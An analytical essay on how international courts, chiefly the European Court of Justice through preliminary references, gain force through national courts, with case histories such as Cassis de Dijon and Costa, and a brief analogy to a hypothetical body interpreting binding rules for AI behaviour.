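# Why links to domestic enforcement make international courts effective, and what could carry an AI interpreter's rulings into model behaviour

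## How a ruling by an international court reaches the people it binds

States create international courts by treaty to decide disputes under international law. The International Court of Justice in The Hague hears cases between states. The European Court of Justice (ECJ) in Luxembourg interprets the law of the European Union (EU). In *Legalized Dispute Resolution*, Keohane, Moravcsik and Slaughter (2000) put the number of international courts and tribunals between seventeen and forty, depending on the definition.

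International courts can declare what the law is, but they cannot seize a bank account, release a prisoner or repeal a statute, because bailiffs, prison governors and legislators work for states. The world as a whole has no police or army, as Keohane and colleagues point out, so a judgment takes effect only when the executive, the legislature or the courts of some state act on it. A body with authority to interpret binding rules for artificial intelligence (AI) would be in a similar position, because it could decide what a rule means but other people would train and run the models.

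### Through a government or through a domestic court

On the government route, the judgment goes to a state, whose government decides how to respond. Keohane and colleagues give the example of a tribunal that finds that state A illegally intervened in the affairs of state B and orders A to pay damages. If A's legislature refuses to approve the money, B can do nothing further under international law except claim more damages. A government still has reasons to comply. Its critics at home can use an adverse judgment against it, and it can rarely get rid of the offending rule, since changing a treaty nearly always takes the consent of every party. Governments usually also decide whether to sue. Where only states can bring cases, a firm or citizen with a grievance has to persuade officials to take it up, and those officials will weigh the harm to diplomatic relations. A citizen whose complaint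 is against her own government has little hope of persuading them.

On the domestic-court route, a judge in the state receives the ruling and applies it in a case already before her. Her judgment has the same force as any other judgment of her court, and the winner can benefit without the government passing a law or issuing an order. Keohane and colleagues use the word "embeddedness" for the extent to which a tribunal's decisions can take effect without government action, and they rate the ECJ high on it.

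A state complies with a ruling when its behaviour matches what the ruling requires, whatever the reason. A state that had already decided to scrap a tariff complies with a judgment against the tariff just as fully as one that gives way under protest. A high compliance rate by itself is therefore weak evidence that a court changed anything.

In the EU, the domestic-court route rests on two doctrines. Direct effect means that individuals can rely on certain EU rules before national courts. Primacy, also called supremacy, means that a national court must set aside national law that conflicts with EU law. The court leaves the conflicting provision unapplied, but the provision stays in the statute book until the legislature removes it. A trader may need direct effect to invoke EU law in court, and she needs primacy to prevent the judge from applying a conflicting national statute anyway. The Treaty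 of Rome, the 1957 founding treaty of what became the EU, does not explicitly state either doctrine. The ECJ developed both in its case law, beginning with *Van Gend en Loos* (1963) and *Costa* (1964).

### The preliminary reference, step by step

The preliminary reference links national courts to the ECJ. A national court sends the ECJ a question on EU law, pauses its own case, and receives a preliminary ruling in answer. The legal basis is Article 267 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which older writing cites by its Treaty of Rome number, Article 177. *Preliminary References to the European Court of Justice* (Broberg and Fenger, 2014) traces the idea to Italy and Germany, where ordinary courts already sent certain questions to a constitutional court, and to a French arrangement between ordinary and administrative courts. The drafters of the Treaty of Rome had no earlier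 example of an international court cooperating with national courts in this way.

A reference starts with an ordinary lawsuit, such as an importer's challenge to a customs office or a dismissed worker's claim against an employer. One side argues that an EU rule decides the matter, and the judge is unsure what the rule means. According to a practitioners' guide to the Cypriot courts on Mondaq, a legal commentary website, the parties can suggest a reference but cannot force one, and the judge may make one without being asked.

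The doubt has to matter to the outcome, so the ECJ can answer even an important question only when a lawsuit depends on it. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Vorlagen zur Vorabentscheidung* (2026), a press release of 19 November, summarises a case in which the ECJ turned away a reference on this ground. Spielerschutz Sigma, an Austrian company, finances lawsuits by gamblers who want their losses back from online casinos with Maltese licences. In 2023 Malta changed its gambling law to stop its courts from enforcing the resulting Austrian judgments. A legal adviser hired by the company concluded that the change plainly breached EU law and that Maltese courts would not apply it in enforcement proceedings, but a Maltese court then did. The company sued her in Vienna to recover her fee and its losses, and the Vienna court asked the ECJ whether the Maltese law was compatible with EU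 law. The ECJ did not answer the question, holding that the Vienna court did not need the answer to decide a claim against an adviser.

A judge who refers a question to the ECJ must explain in writing the subject of the dispute and the facts, the national law that applies, and the reasons for asking, according to training material from the Academy of European Law (ERA, 2025). The ECJ was not always strict about this. In the 1960s it received fewer than eight references a year, and according to Broberg and Fenger it took care not to discourage more. It accepted loosely drafted questions and declined to examine whether they were relevant. It tightened the conditions only in the mid-1990s, when its caseload was much larger.

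Meanwhile the national case stops. The judge may still order measures to protect a party from irreparable loss during the wait, according to training material from the European Institute of Public Administration (EIPA). The wait can be long. In 1975 the ECJ took six months on average to answer a reference. In 2025 its proceedings of all kinds averaged 16.7 months, a month less than the year before, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judicial statistics 2025* (2026).

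Every reference goes first to the ECJ. Since October 2024, the ECJ has passed some to the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The rules on the transfer from the Court of Justice to the General Court* (2024) describes the arrangement, which covers references that fall wholly within six mostly technical fields: value added tax, excise duties, the customs code, tariff classification, compensation for air and other passengers, and emissions trading. The General Court's answers have the same value as the ECJ's, though the ECJ can exceptionally review one that seriously threatens the consistency of EU law.

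When a national court refers a question, the ECJ says only what an EU rule means or whether an act of an EU institution is valid. As Broberg and Fenger explain, it makes no finding on the facts or on national law, and in principle it does not apply EU law to the dispute. It addresses its ruling to the referring court alone. That court must follow the ruling when it decides the case, so Keohane and colleagues understate the force of these rulings when they call them advisory opinions.

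The national judge then decides the case without further involvement from the ECJ, and only the national judgment is enforceable against the parties. Wells (2022), in *European Union Law in the Member State Courts*, contrasts this with the United States, where the Supreme Court can hear an appeal from a state court on a point of federal law and reverse the decision. National court decisions cannot be appealed to the ECJ. The ECJ's interpretation therefore gains the full force of a domestic judgment, but the ECJ cannot directly correct a judge who misreads or ignores it.

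Under Article 267 (in the treaty's *Part Six Institutional and Financial Provisions*), any court or tribunal of a member state may refer a question to the Court of Justice if it considers the answer necessary for its judgment, and a court whose decisions nobody can appeal must do so. A lower-court judge may refer a question even when a higher court in her own country has already settled it, so she can in effect bypass that court. The duty to refer has exceptions. *Liability for infringement of EU law* (2026), from the Court of Justice of the European Union, reports that a top court's wrongful failure to refer may help an injured person establish that the state owes damages.

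### Cassis de Dijon

The best-known reference concerned Cassis de Dijon, a French blackcurrant liqueur containing 15 to 20 per cent alcohol. On 14 September 1976 Rewe-Zentral, an importer in Cologne, asked the German Federal Monopoly Administration for Spirits for permission to import it along with other French spirits. The administration replied three days later that Rewe needed no permission to import the liqueur but could not sell it in Germany, where spirits generally had to contain at least 32 per cent alcohol and fruit liqueurs at least 25 per cent. The Court of Justice of the European Communities ruled on the reference in *Judgment of the Court of Justice, Rewe-Zentral, Case 120/78* (1979).

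Rewe sued in the administrative court at Darmstadt, which passed the case to the Finance Court of Hesse. In April 1978 the Finance Court suspended the case and sent two questions to the ECJ. One concerned state monopolies, and the ECJ found the treaty article on them irrelevant. The other concerned Article 30 of the treaty, which barred member states from restricting the quantity of imports from one another or taking measures with an equivalent effect. The Finance Court asked whether a minimum alcohol requirement was such a measure if it kept the traditional products of other member states off the German market.

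The German government argued that weak spirits build up a tolerance for alcohol more easily than strong ones. It also argued that a producer who uses less alcohol gains an unfair advantage, because tax makes alcohol by far the most expensive ingredient, and that if Rewe won, the laxest member state would set the standard for all the others. The ECJ accepted that states may keep product rules that obstruct trade where the rules are necessary for purposes such as public health, fair trading or consumer protection, but not that this rule was necessary. Shoppers could already buy a very wide range of weak drinks, people drank much of the strong kind diluted, and a label showing origin and alcohol content would give buyers the information they needed. On 20 February 1979, nine months after the questions arrived, the ECJ ruled that the prohibition in Article 30 covers a national minimum alcohol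 content when a state applies it to drinks lawfully on sale in another member state.

No foreign government brought this case. France did not submit observations, although its distillers stood to gain. Denmark did, out of concern for its cherry wine. Keohane and colleagues observe of this dispute that a referral costs a litigant the same whether the interest at stake is narrow or broad. A dispute over one consignment of liqueur could therefore produce a rule for every drink in every member state.

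The formal answer interprets Article 30 without mentioning Rewe, the liqueur or the German statute. It leaves the rest, including Rewe's legal costs, to the Finance Court. Even so, it is hard to see how that court could have upheld the German minimum afterwards. Interpreting EU law is much less distinct from applying it than textbooks suggest when, as here, the question describes the national rule so closely that the answer more or less decides whether the rule is compatible with EU law.

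The file also describes an earlier attempt to change the rules by putting pressure on the government. In 1974 the European Commission, the EU's executive, opened proceedings against Germany over its minimum alcohol rules. According to Rewe, these led the government to amend the rules in December 1976, but only in part. The German government replied that the earlier dispute was mainly about aniseed liqueurs. Pressure on the government had therefore brought some change, but the change did not cover Cassis de Dijon.

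### What an AI interpreter would have to reach

A developer typically sets out how an AI model should behave in a specification, a written document that some developers call a constitution. The model itself is a very large set of numbers, which the developer adjusts in training, first on a large amount of text and then on example answers and grades for the model's own answers. The grades come from people or from a judge model, an AI model that decides whether an answer follows a rule. Training makes the kinds of answer that get high grades more likely. Once the model is in use, the developer and its business customers add instructions, which the model receives with each user's request, and filters, separate programs that block certain requests or answers. Adding a sentence to the specification therefore has no effect on a model already in use until someone retrains the model or changes its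 instructions or filters.

An AI interpreter is a body, existing or proposed, with authority to decide what a binding rule on AI behaviour means in a disputed case. Proposals for an AI court are one version. The rule might be a value floor, a minimum that no developer, customer or country may relax. Like the ECJ in a reference, the interpreter would settle the meaning and leave the application to others, so its rulings would need a channel, meaning a route to the people or systems whose behaviour they are meant to change. Regulators, courts, contracts or the training process could serve as channels. The comparison with the ECJ is loose because a model handles enormous numbers of requests with no judge present, while the Finance Court of Hesse had one case and could read the ruling before deciding it. Someone therefore has to build the interpreter's ruling into the system before the next request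 arrives.

Suppose that a value floor forbids AI systems to help anyone unmask anonymous critics. A company that is losing customers because of a hostile anonymous account asks an AI agent, a model that carries out work in several steps with tools such as web search, to gather everything the account has posted publicly and arrange it in one file by date, place and phrasing. The file names nobody. The developer says that the floor does not apply, because every post was already public and the agent identified no one. The critic says that someone with the file would need little further effort to identify her. The interpreter rules that the floor also covers an agent that only compiles public posts. No such floor, interpreter or ruling exists, but if they did, the critic would be no safer until deployed agents stopped producing such files. Whoever changed the agents' behaviour would also have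 to keep them willing to compile, for example, a named politician's public statements.

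## Theories of why links to national courts make rulings effective

Embeddedness is one of three features that Keohane and colleagues use to explain why some international courts change governments' behaviour and others rarely do. The other two are independence and access. Judges are independent to the extent that they can decide a case without deferring to the governments it concerns. That depends on who appoints them and for how long, how much room the law leaves for interpretation, and whether the court has enough money and staff. Access is how easily anyone other than a government can bring a case.

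In an interstate tribunal, governments control who judges, who may sue and whether a judgment takes effect. Private parties have access to a transnational tribunal, and domestic courts apply its rulings largely outside government control. Both are simplified models. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) is close to the interstate model and the ECJ to the transnational one, and many other courts fall between them.

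Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty that governed world trade until 1995, a panel's decision needed the consent of every member, including the government that had lost. Keohane and colleagues therefore score GATT's embeddedness as low. The World Trade Organization (WTO), which succeeded GATT, removed this veto, so a panel's decision now binds the parties unless the members unanimously reject it. But domestic courts don't have to enforce WTO decisions or ICJ judgments, so both score moderate. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg hears complaints that states have violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Its score ranges from low to high, depending on whether the state has made the convention part of its domestic law. The ECJ scores high because national courts apply its rulings even against their own governments.

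| Tribunal | Independence | Access | Embeddedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GATT panels | Moderate | Low to moderate | Low |
| WTO panels | Moderate | Low to moderate | Moderate |
| ICJ | Moderate | Low to moderate | Moderate |
| European Court of Human Rights, since 1999 | High | High | Low to high |
| ECJ | High | High | High |

These scores make the theory hard to test. The ECJ scores high on every feature and the ICJ on none, so comparing them cannot show which feature made the difference. Keohane and colleagues find that courts with open access hear far more cases a year, but hearing more cases does not necessarily mean that a court's rulings are obeyed.

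### How a domestic order puts pressure on a government

Where no domestic court will enforce a judgment, much of the pressure to comply must come from other governments, which can withhold trade concessions or threaten other penalties. This can work well between equals but works badly when one state depends heavily on the other, because the dependent state suffers more from any breakdown in trade. A powerful state can also use bargaining to avoid complying. After a GATT panel ruled for Mexico against an American law that protected dolphins from tuna fishing, the United States induced Mexico to drop the case before the judgment could take effect.

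If an importer relies on an international ruling in a domestic court and the judge sets aside an import charge, customs officials will normally obey the court and stop collecting it. Ministers could have resisted an interstate tribunal's ruling by doing nothing, but to keep the charge now they must act against their own judiciary, for example by telling officials to ignore the judgment.

People who gain from a ruling have a reason to defend it and to bring further cases. Many importers and exporters, for example, learned that the European Court of Justice could hold governments to the tariff cuts they had promised. Each ruling also raises new questions and makes the court better known to other potential litigants. According to Keohane and colleagues, a government that wants to reverse course therefore faces organised opposition at home as well as complaints from abroad.

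Keohane and colleagues conjecture that, other things being equal, states are more likely to comply with judgments that enforce an international commitment if the commitment is firmly embedded in domestic law. They also conjecture that embedding works best among liberal democracies, which respect the rule of law and give individuals access to the courts. They expect states to rely almost entirely on interstate methods when dealing with non-democracies. Even among democracies, they suggest, trust in transnational tribunals may vary with the political independence of domestic judges.

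The argument is restricted to democracies because a domestic court order puts pressure on a government only where ignoring judges has serious consequences. If ministers routinely override their own courts, an international court gains little from links to those courts.

### Limits of the theory

Keohane and colleagues call their article exploratory and do not claim to have tested its conjectures. They conclude only that embeddedness probably makes compliance more likely when no strong political reaction works against it.

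A more serious difficulty appears in a note to their scores, where they explain that the ECJ's embeddedness is not a formal attribute of the treaty system. The court acquired it by successfully asserting its legal authority through direct effect and primacy, which national courts accepted. The high score therefore partly reflects that national courts were already following the ECJ, and to that extent it cannot explain why they did. If national courts had rejected primacy in the 1960s, the ECJ would score lower under the same treaty. Its effectiveness may be partly due to whatever led judges to accept these doctrines, such as the new power over legislation that they gained.

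The European Court of Human Rights should be a good test, because its embeddedness differs from state to state while the judges and the convention stay the same. Its effectiveness has varied considerably, but Keohane and colleagues concede that embeddedness does not seem to explain the variation well.

GATT also fits the theory poorly. It had the lowest embeddedness score, yet according to research by Robert Hudec, it dealt effectively with about 80 per cent of its cases by the late 1980s. Keohane and colleagues, who cite this research, attribute the result to political decisions by governments. Firms and industry groups pressed governments to bring cases, and exporters had reason to fear retaliation if their own government broke the rules. States can therefore comply at a high rate without domestic enforcement when powerful groups at home want them to. The link to domestic courts should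 matter most where those groups are weak or where the complaint is against the complainant's own government.

### Helfer and Slaughter's checklist

Slaughter had already worked on the question with Laurence Helfer, another law professor. Helfer and Slaughter (1997), in *Toward a Theory of Effective Supranational Adjudication*, collected the features that observers and participants credited for the success of the ECJ and the European Court of Human Rights. They arranged thirteen of them in a checklist, according to who can control them:

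- **The states that create the court** control its composition, its capacity to handle cases, its power to find facts for itself, and the legal status of the treaty it applies.
- **The judges** control their awareness of their audience, their neutrality towards political interests, their willingness to proceed in small steps, the quality of their reasoning, their exchanges with other courts, and the form of their opinions.
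- **Often neither states nor judges** control the nature of the violations, the presence of independent domestic institutions that are committed to the rule of law and responsive to citizens, or the cultural and political similarity of the member states.

Helfer and Slaughter define an effective court as one that secures compliance by convincing domestic institutions to use their power on its behalf, either directly or through pressure from private litigants. A traditional international court deals with a state through its head of state or foreign ministry. A court that private parties can reach can also build relationships with judges, administrative agencies and legislative committees, each of which may have its own reasons to cooperate. Helfer and Slaughter include awareness of audience in their list of factors because judges need to recognise the domestic groups that could press a government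 to comply.

The definition, however, makes the domestic route part of what success means, so a tribunal that obtained compliance entirely through pressure between governments would not count as effective, even if states followed its judgments faithfully. The checklist also comes from two courts that most observers already considered successful, and failed courts may share many of the same features. Helfer and Slaughter say they have not tested the factors systematically, which would require more tribunals with a wider range of results.

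Their most useful evidence for the link compares two kinds of case at the ECJ: references from national courts, and suits against member states brought by other member states or the European Commission. States have hesitated to sue one another, the Commission was at first reluctant to sue them, and compliance with the resulting judgments has been mixed. The ECJ's rulings on references have had roughly the same effect as domestic judgments. The judges and the member states are the same in both kinds of case, which suggests that the route through national courts explains the difference. The comparison is not controlled, however, because a suit by the Commission may concern a rule that a government badly wants to keep, while many references concern rules that matter little to ministers.

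### Political union as a rival explanation

Posner and Yoo (2005), in *Judicial Independence in International Tribunals*, attribute the ECJ's success to Europe's political and economic union. They mainly argue against independent judges. They claim that tribunals are more useful to governments when the judges depend on those governments' goodwill, because such judges stay within the range of outcomes both sides of a dispute can accept. The ECJ is an obvious counterexample, since its judges are independent and compliance is relatively high, though less complete than lawyers often claim.

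Posner and Yoo answer that independent courts can work inside a political community. A domestic court has officials who enforce its judgments and a legislature that can change the law when judges go wrong. The EU has no such enforcement agency, but its members share a legislature, a bureaucracy and a decades-old commitment to unity. Posner and Yoo say relations between EU members are more like those between Illinois and Indiana than those between Indonesia and Peru. On this view, national courts cooperate with the ECJ because Europe was already uniting, so national courts elsewhere could not be expected to treat a similar court the same way.

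Yet Posner and Yoo also write that the French government was willing to ignore ECJ judgments but not its own courts, which can order it to comply with those judgments. France appears to have defied an ECJ ruling against its import quota on bananas, for example. Such orders from national courts are the mechanism that Keohane and colleagues describe. The government's commitment to Europe was the same whichever court gave the order, so that commitment alone cannot explain why it treated the two differently.

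Posner and Yoo argue that governments avoided a constitutional crisis because they, their courts and many interest groups all wanted integration. The disagreement is therefore about why governments obey their own courts in these cases. If they obey because defying any domestic court damages a government, the link should also work in other regions with strong courts. If they obey because they want integration, the link should fail where governments do not want it.

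Helfer and Slaughter (2005), in *Why States Create International Tribunals*, reply that Posner and Yoo never make clear what counts as a political community. Posner and Yoo also apply the idea to the European Court of Human Rights, which then had 45 member states, including Russia, Turkey and Azerbaijan. The WTO had 147 members and no political union, yet Posner and Yoo rate it as both independent and effective. Helfer and Slaughter also object that the analysis leaves out access and embeddedness. Every tribunal that Posner and Yoo rate as ineffective hears only disputes between states, while they rate both European courts, which hear private parties' cases, as effective.

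The reply weakens Posner and Yoo's theory more than it shows that embeddedness matters. The WTO succeeded with only moderate embeddedness, and the tribunals that Posner and Yoo rate as effective also include GATT and ad hoc arbitration, both closed to private parties. Posner and Yoo also do not accept that compliance with the European Court of Human Rights is known to be high. They cite research in which nearly 80 per cent of states' responses to its judgments took the form of legislation. Embeddedness in domestic courts explains the court's record poorly, perhaps in part because parliaments do much of the work of carrying out its judgments.

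A high compliance rate is weak evidence of a court's influence, and Helfer and Slaughter add that a low rate can also mislead. A court that enforces demanding commitments may see less compliance and still change behaviour a great deal. This affects any comparison between the ECJ and interstate tribunals, because private litigants can use the ECJ to challenge national rules that no government would have chosen to take to court.

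The two sides agree more than their exchange suggests. Helfer and Slaughter's checklist includes cultural and political similarity, and they accept that other regions cannot quickly reproduce Europe's liberal democracies and strong courts. The two sides still disagree about whether political union produces compliance by itself or creates favourable conditions for links to domestic courts to produce it.

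### Governments' interests

Some political scientists, including Geoffrey Garrett, doubt that national courts were acting against their governments' wishes. As Keohane and colleagues summarise the argument, the member states believed that economic integration was in their interest but needed a way to hold one another to the bargain, so they set up a court. A national court that followed the ECJ was therefore doing what its government wanted, even if the government had argued the opposite before the ECJ. Posner and Yoo add that, on this view, ECJ judges want to expand EU law but serve renewable terms, so they avoid decisions that the most powerful member states strongly oppose.

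A government can have good reason to fight a case it is better off losing. A ministry may defend a protectionist rule because a domestic industry demands it, even though the country as a whole gains from a system in which every member state loses such cases.

Keohane and colleagues counter with examples of national courts that followed EU law despite political pressure. A lower German finance court insisted on applying an ECJ judgment over the opposition of a higher finance court and the German government. France's Court of Cassation accepted the primacy of EU law while legislators were threatening to remove some of its jurisdiction. Keohane and colleagues also argue that the governments did not plan the system. They report that a low-level German customs official suggested the reference procedure during the treaty negotiations, and that the founding states intended a court much closer to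 an interstate tribunal.

These examples show that some judges resisted their governments, but they do not refute an explanation based on long-term interests, because governments may come to value an arrangement they did not design. Member states later strengthened the ECJ's enforcement powers while limiting its jurisdiction, which suggests that they found its work useful but wanted to keep it within bounds. Garrett's explanation is weak in that it fits almost any act of obedience, since one can always claim that the government was better off losing the case.

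Even if Garrett is right, a government's promise to open its market is more believable when its own judges will enforce it, so governments that wanted to bind one another had good reason to accept such enforcement. Helfer and Slaughter argue similarly in their 2005 reply that states create independent tribunals to make their commitments credible, then use political and legal controls to keep the judges within limits. If so, the link to national courts can make an individual ruling effective even when a government dislikes it, but only as long as most governments still want the system as a whole.

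### The loss of safety valves

According to Keohane and colleagues, the political scientists Judith Goldstein and Lisa Martin argue that stricter legal procedures remove loopholes that act as safety valves, so political pressure builds up for drastic changes in the rules themselves. A government that cannot bend a trade rule for an industry in trouble, for example, may turn against the agreement. Goldstein and Martin warned that the WTO could therefore undermine the progress towards freer trade that GATT's weaker procedures had brought about.

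Domestic enforcement closes one of these loopholes. Under an interstate tribunal, a government can delay or strike a deal, as the United States did with Mexico. Once a domestic judge has applied the ruling, resisting it takes more drastic steps. Legislators can try to curb the courts, as some French legislators threatened to do, or governments can try to change the law that the international court applies. Posner and Yoo report that member states have tried collectively to constrain the ECJ through EU legislation and have proposed treaty changes.

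Keohane and colleagues accept part of the objection. They write that international law needs a shared political purpose and shared standards of legitimacy to succeed, and that embedding is more promising where these exist, as in the EU. But backlash also happens where enforcement is weak. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction in response to a case brought by Nicaragua, and France had earlier done the same over its nuclear tests in the South Pacific, although neither country faced a domestic court about to enforce an ICJ judgment.

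It is also unclear how much governments use safety valves. Goldstein and Martin themselves observe that governments seldom invoked GATT's escape clause, arguably because they would have had to compensate other countries in ways that hurt another domestic industry. The clause may have reassured governments when they signed, but that benefit is hard to measure.

### Evidence that would separate the theories

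Embeddedness, political union and governments' interests could explain a high rate of compliance with the ECJ equally well. Comparisons in which only one of them varies are more informative.

Looking at a single EU government holds political union constant. If union explains compliance, that government should respond similarly to an ECJ judgment and to an order from its own court applying the judgment. The French example and the ECJ's better record on references both suggest otherwise, but a proper test would compare disputes that are on similar subjects and similarly burdensome to comply with. Some courts outside Europe receive references from national judges in states that have no political union, which makes it possible to test embeddedness without union. If embeddedness matters, these courts should secure more compliance than interstate tribunals dealing with the same governments, at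 least where domestic judges are independent, whereas on Posner and Yoo's account they should do no better.

Testing Garrett's explanation requires evidence of what a government wanted before its courts ruled, such as internal papers or the money it stood to lose. Inferring its wishes from its later compliance would assume that the explanation is correct. The evidence would support Garrett if national courts followed the ECJ only when little was at stake for their governments, and count against him if they regularly enforced rulings that governments had good reason to resist.

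Access and embeddedness are easiest to separate at the European Court of Human Rights. Researchers can compare compliance before and after a state made the convention part of domestic law, in states where individuals could already complain to the court. If compliance rose after the change but did not also rise in other states, that would be evidence for embeddedness, since access had stayed the same.

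Testing the safety-valve objection requires a longer period and different measures. Researchers would have to count withdrawals from treaties, attempts to limit courts' powers, and refusals to accept new commitments, because a system can lose political support while governments still comply with its judgments.

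## Case histories of national courts adopting European rulings

The ECJ became embedded because national judges accepted direct effect and primacy. Researchers have studied why they did so using records of the treaty negotiations, court files, newspapers, and interviews with judges and lawyers.

### The origin of Article 177

Keohane and colleagues report, without citing a source, that a German customs official suggested Article 177, which they call an incidental provision. Boerger-De Smedt's later study, *Negotiating the Foundations of European Law, 1950–57* (2012), points to a more deliberate origin. It draws on diplomatic archives in France, Germany and the Benelux countries and on interviews with negotiators. She argues that most of the governments consciously chose not to give the European Communities, the forerunners of the EU, a constitutional basis. But a few politicians and jurists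 managed to put provisions into the treaties, including the preliminary reference, that later made a constitutional practice possible.

These jurists seem to have had some freedom. Maurice Faure, who led the French delegation, allegedly told the jurist Georges Vedel not to pay too much attention to the French foreign ministry's restrictive comments on the court. Vedel told this story forty years later, so it is weak evidence on its own. But the procedure also had Italian and German models, which Broberg and Fenger describe, and Alter's *The European Union's Legal System and Domestic Policy* names the same two countries. A German official may well have suggested the procedure at some point, since one of the models was German, but it is much harder to believe that it got into the treaty by accident.

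Keohane and colleagues are more convincing when they say that governments did not foresee what national courts would do with the procedure. According to Alter, the member states wanted a check on the new European institutions. If a trader thought that a European regulation went beyond the treaty, a national court could ask the ECJ whether the regulation was valid. The treaty provided a separate procedure for breaches by governments, and the legal historian Morten Rasmussen describes that procedure as politicised and without penalties. Boerger-De Smedt finds that the negotiating record contradicts the law professor Joseph Weiler's suggestion that the founding states may have had in mind individual rights that national courts could protect. So a few jurists planned a link between courts, but the governments that signed the treaty mostly did not expect their own judges to use it against them.

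### Van Gend en Loos, Costa and Simmenthal

Three ECJ rulings turned the procedure into a means of challenging national law. In 1960 Van Gend en Loos, a Dutch transport company, imported a chemical from West Germany. Dutch customs had moved the product to a different tariff heading and charged 8 per cent duty instead of the earlier 3 per cent. The company argued that this broke Article 12 of the treaty, which forbade member states to raise customs duties on one another's goods. The Dutch customs tribunal asked the ECJ whether a private company could rely on Article 12.

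The governments that submitted observations said that it could not, and that the treaty left such breaches to the Commission and the other member states. In 1963 the ECJ ruled against them, holding that Article 12 was a clear prohibition that needed no national legislation to take effect, and so gave individuals rights that national courts had to protect. A judge could now apply a treaty rule against her own government at an importer's request, without waiting for the Commission to act. Keohane and colleagues point out that the ECJ was careful to limit direct effect to rules that were clear and specific.

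The ruling left open what a judge should do if her parliament later passed a conflicting statute. That mattered little in the Netherlands, where treaties already took priority over statutes, but a great deal in Italy. Italy nationalised its electricity industry in 1962. Flaminio Costa, a Milan lawyer who owned shares in one of the companies, refused to pay a bill of less than 2,000 lire to ENEL, the new state supplier, and argued that the nationalisation breached the treaty. Because the sum was small, the case went to a local magistrate whose decision nobody could appeal. The Italian Constitutional Court had just held that a later Italian statute prevailed over the treaty, and the Italian government told the ECJ that the magistrate had no right to ask for its ruling.

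The ECJ replied in 1964 that the member states had created a legal system of their own and that no later national law could override it. In principle, a magistrate handling unpaid bills could therefore refuse to apply a conflicting act of parliament. Costa himself gained less, because the ECJ also found that several of the treaty articles he relied on gave individuals no rights.

Under the Italian Constitutional Court's case law, an ordinary judge who thought that a later statute conflicted with EU law still had to suspend the case and ask that court to strike the statute down. In *Simmenthal* (1978), a company that imported beef from France sued for a refund of the fees it had paid for health inspections at the Italian border. The local judge at Susa had already learned from the ECJ that such charges were unlawful, and he ordered repayment. When the tax authorities objected that he should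 have gone to the Constitutional Court first, he referred that question to the ECJ too. The ECJ ruled that every national court must itself set aside a conflicting national provision, without waiting for the legislature or a constitutional court to remove it.

*Simmenthal* mattered in practice because the primacy of EU law helps a litigant much less if only one court in the country can act on it, perhaps years later. The ruling also took away the Constitutional Court's control over when EU law would prevail. The Constitutional Court accepted most of the ruling in 1984.

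### German, French and British courts

In Germany, some lower courts followed the ECJ even when a higher German court had ruled otherwise. Gerda Kloppenburg, a self-employed credit broker, claimed an exemption from value added tax under an EU directive that Germany had not yet put into its own law. In 1981 the Federal Finance Court, Germany's highest tax court, had held in another case that taxpayers could not rely on such directives. The Finance Court of Lower Saxony referred Kloppenburg's case to the ECJ anyway, and in 1984 the ECJ ruled in her favour. The lower court applied the ruling, but the Federal Finance Court overturned its decision in 1985. Two years later the Federal Constitutional Court quashed the Federal Finance Court's judgment, holding that the Federal Finance Court should have either followed the ECJ or referred the case to it again.

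The lower court's defiance brought the issue before the country's most senior judges, but Kloppenburg could win only if a court with authority over the Federal Finance Court sided with the ECJ.

In France the Court of Cassation, the highest court for civil and criminal cases, accepted the primacy of European law over later statutes in 1975. The Jacques Vabre company had imported soluble coffee from the Netherlands and paid a higher tax on it than French producers did. The court upheld a refund, although the French customs statute was newer than the treaty. Legislators complained of government by judges and threatened the court's jurisdiction, but Keohane and colleagues do not say whether they made the threat before or after the ruling. Judges who rule in spite of a threat show more independence than judges who refuse to change course after one.

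The French judges also had a good domestic reason for their decision. Article 55 of the French constitution ranks ratified treaties above statutes, but a few months earlier the Constitutional Council, which reviews French legislation, had declined to enforce that rule. If the ordinary courts had declined too, nobody would have enforced it. Yet the Council of State, the highest administrative court, refused until 1989 to rank the treaty above later statutes. For fourteen years, the force of EU law in France depended partly on which courts heard the dispute.

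Parliament had instructed British courts, in the European Communities Act 1972, to give effect to EU law, but nobody had established whether a court could suspend a later Act that conflicted with it. The Merchant Shipping Act 1988 kept most Spanish-owned fishing boats off the British register to stop them fishing against Britain's EU quotas. Factortame and other companies that owned the boats sued, and needed an immediate order because they could go out of business before the ECJ answered a reference. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held in 1989 that English law gave it no power to suspend an Act of Parliament, and asked the ECJ whether EU law required it to have that power. In June 1990 the ECJ ruled that a court must set aside a national rule if that rule alone prevents it from temporarily protecting EU rights. The Lords then granted the order.

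Keohane and colleagues describe this as British courts overturning the doctrine of parliamentary sovereignty. Lord Bridge, one of the judges, gave a more modest account, writing that Parliament had voluntarily accepted any limits on its sovereignty in 1972. Parliament repealed the 1972 Act when the United Kingdom left the EU, which supports his reading. The episode shows that the link to domestic enforcement can be strong when a legislature has approved it, but that it depends heavily on that approval.

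### Why judges cooperated

Weiler, Anne-Marie Burley (later Anne-Marie Slaughter) and Walter Mattli argued that national judges cooperated because doing so gave them power. Pavone and Kelemen (2019) call this the judicial empowerment thesis in *The Evolving Judicial Politics of European Integration*. Ordinary judges had little power to review statutes, and higher courts could overturn their decisions. By referring a question to the European Court of Justice in Luxembourg, a local judge could challenge a statute or a higher court's case law with that court's backing. Governments could hardly object to the procedure, because they had all accepted it in the treaty.

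Alter's account puts more weight on competition between courts. She calls the ECJ a "second parent" for lower courts, which could turn to it when they disliked a higher national court's answer. Higher courts had more to lose, because a lower court's reference to the ECJ could undo their case law. Alter also rejects Burley and Mattli's claim that self-interest always pushes everyone towards more integration. A court may use EU law against a rival and later resist EU law when it threatens the court's own position.

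Both versions fit the judge at Susa, who avoided having to consult the Constitutional Court, and the Finance Court of Lower Saxony, which bypassed the Federal Finance Court. They fit the Court of Cassation and the House of Lords less well, because neither had a higher ordinary court to bypass and both could point to domestic law that required them to apply the treaty.

Keohane and colleagues list other motives that researchers have proposed. Some judges recognised that the ECJ knew European law better than they did, some preferred the outcome under EU law, and some wanted to help a particular group of litigants, or at least avoid putting it at a disadvantage. Weiler also found that supreme courts accepting primacy for the first time cited foreign supreme courts that had already done so. They may have hesitated to restrict their own state while competing states remained unrestricted, and felt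 safer once they were part of a trend. That would help explain why the most senior courts, which had the least power to gain, eventually accepted primacy.

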